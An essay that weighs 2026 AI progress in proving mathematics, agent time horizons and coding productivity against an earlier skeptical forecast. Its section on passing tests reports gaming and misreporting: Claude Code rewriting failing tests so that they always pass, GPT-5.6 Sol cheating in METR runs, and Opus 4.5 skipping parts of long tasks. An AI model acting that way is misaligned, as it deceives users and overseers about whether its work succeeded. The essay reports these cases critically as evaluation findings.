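Formal checking has made a practical difference. Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while people had retracted several without one.

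A certificate is less help when the definitions are in question. This happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI took the proof to a committee of physicists and mathematicians, who had neither expected nor asked for it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, but that the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). The theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

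This supports part of Ruthenis's original distinction. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to verify partly because people had spent years agreeing on how to state it. For a new theory, somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should, which took five experts in this case. This result is also the closest of these to science, but it gives a rigorous basis to an existing physical theory and is not evidence that AI can find new physics.

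### Where did the ideas come from?

The best evidence of a new idea is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the results that OpenAI released in October. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that if P ≠ NP, then for many optimization problems no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent while reading the AI's proof.

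Proofs in this area usually need a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution that lets a reader tell whether the solution is good by looking at only a few places. Researchers had a few such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof used neither and "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written, full of irrelevant citations and impossible to read without AI help. She suspected that a more natural code might give another proof.

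Her judgement is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs only find the right existing tool, because she knew the existing tools as well as almost anyone and this was not one of them. Other results in the same release also went against experts' expectations. Aaronson says the model found a way to multiply matrices in O(n<sup>9/4</sup>) time, using a completely different approach from the earlier record-holders. It also answered a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most of the field had predicted.

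Humans had little opportunity to supply these ideas along the way. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

The Riemann proof was more of a collaboration. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis, and it failed. In the autumn Alpöge spotted two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a situation where they might be combined for the real problem. One of these ideas was an AI result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline starts with a determinant that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

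Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who handled a similar problem by making certain functions vanish repeatedly at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude tried chaining together several theta lifts, which carry information from one kind of highly symmetric function to another. Claude suggested a chain whose length grows like the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

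Tao had said in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. So far the proof looks more like the second. Someone who shares Ruthenis's view could call that recombination, though so is a great deal of human mathematics. It is also too early to be sure, because Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, still rests on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.

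Human work also contributed to some of the other results. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on fluid equations at the same time as OpenAI, started from a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing for years. Douglas and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its Yang–Mills construction relies on. Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians are still checking his 900-page draft proof.

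The evidence favours the commenter over Ruthenis on the choice of subproblems. Even the short version of the Riemann proof has 794 files, and the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a new mathematical object before it could begin. A system that picked its intermediate goals no better than chance couldn't finish proofs like these from a single prompt, or outpace an expert. The models evidently learned a good deal of the judgement that Ruthenis thought developers could not reward. It is less clear that they learned it from training on theorems, because larger pretrained models may also have contributed.

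### Who chose the questions?

Humans chose nearly all of these problems. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, Khot the Unique Games Conjecture and Leslie Valiant the VP versus VNP problem. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. In November, an AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he and Andris Ambainis had asked this precise question in 2009. OpenAI also chose the list of 4,000 problems.

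The failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August comes closest to an exception. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them behave as it requires. Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to settle the whole hypothesis, instead raised this bound to 67.2%. Claude found a smaller, worthwhile goal that it could reach, but the goal was well known and mathematicians had been making progress on it for decades. It would be much stronger evidence if a model had proposed a new question that other people then started to work on.

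None of these results is a new conjecture or a new field, and none is in agent foundations, where Ruthenis had asked for useful hypotheses. One reason may be that it takes longer to recognise a good question than to check a proof. A conjecture that a model made in October could hardly have proved fruitful by December. Companies also have a reason to aim their models at famous problems, which everyone already agrees are important. Moshkovitz imagined mathematics becoming heavenly for people with "vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement", which would leave the choice of direction to humans, at least for a while.

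In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson criticizes this sort of reservation, describing people who say they will rethink everything once AI does some particular thing, and then name a new thing when it does. The criticism is only partly fair to Ruthenis, who said in March 2025 that choosing conjectures was the real test and had not changed that test since. But Ruthenis also expected models not to solve mathematics, and by any ordinary meaning of "solve", they are now well on the way to doing so.

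Automated proof might also make it easier to judge which definitions are worth using. Ruthenis suggested that someone trying to formalise a confused subject, such as agent foundations, could propose one set of definitions after another and have an LLM work out which theorems follow from each. They could recognise a good set by the rich, connected theory it led to. If so, a machine that could only prove theorems would still speed up the search for new frameworks. A human would propose the definitions at first, though it's not obvious that this would be necessary for long.

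People who accept all the results still disagree about how far the ability extends. Williams thinks whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Ruthenis predicted something similar about training on checkable tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. Ruthenis had made the same point about the "sleepwalking Singularity", since a computer can measure whether a new model predicts text better or scores higher on a benchmark. Ruthenis gave that scenario a probability of only 5%. The results in mathematics are a good reason to raise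 that estimate, even for someone who still thinks that LLMs lack general intelligence.

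## Have AI agents learned to stay on course through long, messy tasks?

A computer can check a model's proof, but most long tasks have no such check. Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected much faster progress, both thought AI most needed long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long task without losing track of it. Kokotajlo thought LLMs had been gaining this ability for years, while Ruthenis thought they probably hadn't gained much of it and wouldn't soon. Kokotajlo proposed in the comments on *A Bear Case* that this was their central disagreement, and Ruthenis agreed.

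Kokotajlo expected companies to train models on a wide variety of tasks, perhaps doubling the number of tasks and their average length every six months. Models would learn skills on short tasks and apply them to longer ones. He thought it more likely than not that AI would "solve" software engineering within a few years, meaning that a scientist at an AI company could lead a team of AIs instead of engineers. He expected the probability of this to reach 50% in 2028.

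Ruthenis predicted that training agents to stay on course through long tasks would "somehow not work." In Ruthenis's account, a model represents a problem by combining templates it has memorised, and a large project eventually stops resembling any combination of them. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so it can't teach a better way of representing the project unless the model first stumbles on one. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that worked at any length, but OpenAI had to keep training new models to reason for longer. Ruthenis expected agents to follow the same pattern, with each small increase in task length requiring steeply more compute.

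Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, was bearish for a slightly different reason. He thought LLMs struggle with large amounts of interconnected knowledge that isn't on the internet, such as the odd constraints of one company's software. An LLM has to fit this knowledge into its context window, the text it can consider at once, while a person absorbs it over weeks or months.

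Byrnes imagined firing Alice in the middle of a job and replacing her with Bob, a smart generalist off the street. If Bob could continue smoothly after a brief look at her notes, Byrnes thought future LLMs could probably do the job, however long it was. Kokotajlo thought automating such jobs would be enough to speed up AI research significantly. Ruthenis doubted that many real jobs were like this, and added that even in those, Alice would have to know what to put in the notes.

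### Measuring the length of a task

The best-known measurements come from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to its success rate. The curve has the form

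p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where *t* is the task's length for a human and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. This measures difficulty, not how long the model runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

When Ruthenis wrote the post, METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about a year later, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is about 14 times as long, so the horizon doubled almost four times in a year, or about once every three months. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 2.7 hours.

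The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doubling a task's length doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was therefore easier than it looked. This doesn't explain the growth since Ruthenis's post, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was already past 30 minutes.

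By mid-2026 the models had become too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In November METR added much longer tasks for the update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

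The 3.6-month doubling time in November amounts to tenfold growth a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier update, had already found. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the companies' compute, but there was little sign of this yet.

These numbers contradict Ruthenis's prediction that horizons would grow only a little at a time. They are weaker evidence about how much compute longer horizons require, because companies were also spending far more on training, but they do rule out the steepest version of the claim. If every extra hour had doubled the compute a model needed, going from 12 hours to 40 would have taken 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 270 million, times as much. But if horizons and compute both grow tenfold a year, each extra hour takes about as much additional compute as the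 one before.

### Wyeth's bet

Cole Wyeth, who supplied Ruthenis's picture of scattered abilities, had a bet with Kokotajlo about METR's results. In 2025 Wyeth suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion created by overfitting to benchmarks, and he expected METR's measurements to show this before they reached eight hours.

The score for Opus 4.6 settled the bet in Kokotajlo's favour. For a couple of months Wyeth had expected to lose, but was still surprised by the score, and wrote that both had hoped Kokotajlo would be wrong. Kokotajlo asked for his winnings to go to the charity GiveDirectly.

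Wyeth had already written in late 2025 that the original view was not holding up well. Wyeth had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale and had been very sceptical that the techniques behind text generation would also work for reinforcement learning. After the bet, Wyeth thought very short timelines were more likely than not. Some narrower predictions seemed to have held, such as that it would be difficult to get models to reason in internal signals instead of words. In late 2025 Wyeth still saw long sequences of decisions, as in Pokémon, as by far the models' biggest weakness.

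### Are the tasks too clean?

Even before looking at METR's benchmark, Ruthenis suspected that it unintentionally made the models look more capable than they were. METR's own list of ways the benchmark differs from real work seemed to confirm this. Ruthenis thought the test environments were so tidy that they left little room for error and made the correct solution the easiest one to reach.

METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents did worse on messier ones. It designs the tasks to be self-contained, so that a new hire or freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours. METR is therefore mostly testing jobs that Bob could do. Byrnes expected LLMs to get good at those, so the long horizons are a problem for Ruthenis's view but not for Byrnes's.

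Better evidence on messy work comes from the AI companies, which can see how agents do on their employees' own tasks. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

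Two months later the company published more detailed results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs a finished model.

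Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's results with the METR-style horizons expected from the models' scores on Epoch's index. He used the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same model, the expected horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed. For the best models of early September, the expected horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam gives this as 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

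If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks more than ten times as long, their success rate falls quite slowly with length, so many failures on short tasks must have some cause other than agents losing their way. One possible cause is missing context, as Byrnes would expect. Another is that some tasks are impossible as stated, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his post. If one task in five were impossible, nobody could score above 80% at any length.

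In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

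### Months of programming

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes in unusual detail how coding agents improved from late 2025. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.) The author found that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations again.

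The author gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After one to two hours of written guidance and a few reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low.

The author estimated that on tasks like these, which are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be only about four times as long. The 90% horizon was much shorter.

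Most of the difference comes from how easily the work can be checked. An agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails, and repeat this for as long as the budget lasts, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Easy checking helps the company train the model on such tasks and later helps the model check its own work.

The agents still made mistakes that would have been obvious to someone who knew little about the project, often because they had lost track of the project as a whole. The author thought 15 minutes of tips a day from a person would help them a lot. So Ruthenis was partly right about the weakness, but wrong to think it would stop agents from completing large projects, since repeated testing can keep an agent on course even when it understands the project poorly.

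Agents can struggle even when their results are easy to check, though. On one such machine-learning problem, which people had already optimised heavily, they made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Agents also do worse where they can't easily test their progress, because they have trouble recognising their own mistakes. On small research projects, the biggest obstacle was that they made questionable choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. The author thought this kind of judgement was improving substantially more slowly than agents' general ability.

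In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The tools dated from early 2025, before agents improved, so the result supports Ruthenis's scepticism about productivity at the time but is a poor guide to 2026. METR has since changed the experiment's design. Such a trial also needs developers who will do some of their work without AI, and people who rely on agents all day may be reluctant to do that.

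### Passing the test and missing the point

Ruthenis warned that agents trained to pass tests would learn to do that rather than what the customer wanted. Users were already complaining in early 2025 that Claude Code rewrote failing tests so that they always passed. Ruthenis argued that an automated researcher with this habit would be close to useless, because nobody could trust its results, whether positive or negative.

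In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated in some runs. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Ruthenis was right about the danger, which still affected a new OpenAI model more than a year after the post. Redwood Research described a milder form of the problem in Claude Opus 4.5, which often skipped large parts of a long task, although better prompts and supporting software mostly made up for this.

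An agent can also fail to do what people wanted without cheating. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in a popular benchmark, either for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those conventions are a good example of the local knowledge Byrnes had in mind.

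### Pokémon and unfamiliar games

Finishing a game like Pokémon takes thousands of decisions in sequence, and a player who loses track of the goal can wander in circles for hours. Claude was doing roughly that when Ruthenis wrote the post. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red that August, but both used software built for the purpose. Gemini's included a route-finding tool and information taken directly from the game's memory. Wyeth objected in 2025 that LLMs could win only with such elaborate help. Ruthenis's test was whether they could play competently through general ability alone, so these wins don't count against Ruthenis's argument.

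AI has had mixed results on unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra mastered the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but AI struggled with Epoch AI's board game. These results are compatible because a puzzle game may need only a few discoveries, while a player of a long board game benefits from building up an understanding over many attempts.

### Jobs and productivity

If agents make skilled people more productive, the gains should appear first at AI companies. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to speed up by less because research has many other bottlenecks. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. In November a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR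 redact the most compelling evidence. Such gains are compatible with the forecast by Ruthenis, who allowed that an experienced programmer with AI might do the work of a small team.

Ruthenis's expectation that companies would be making a mistake by replacing staff with AI is less clearly right. The payments company Klarna, which had boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents, began hiring people for that work again in 2025. That was a partial reversal, but Klarna did not "crash and burn", and it listed its shares in New York the same year. Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so layoffs attributed to AI are a poor measure of what it can do.
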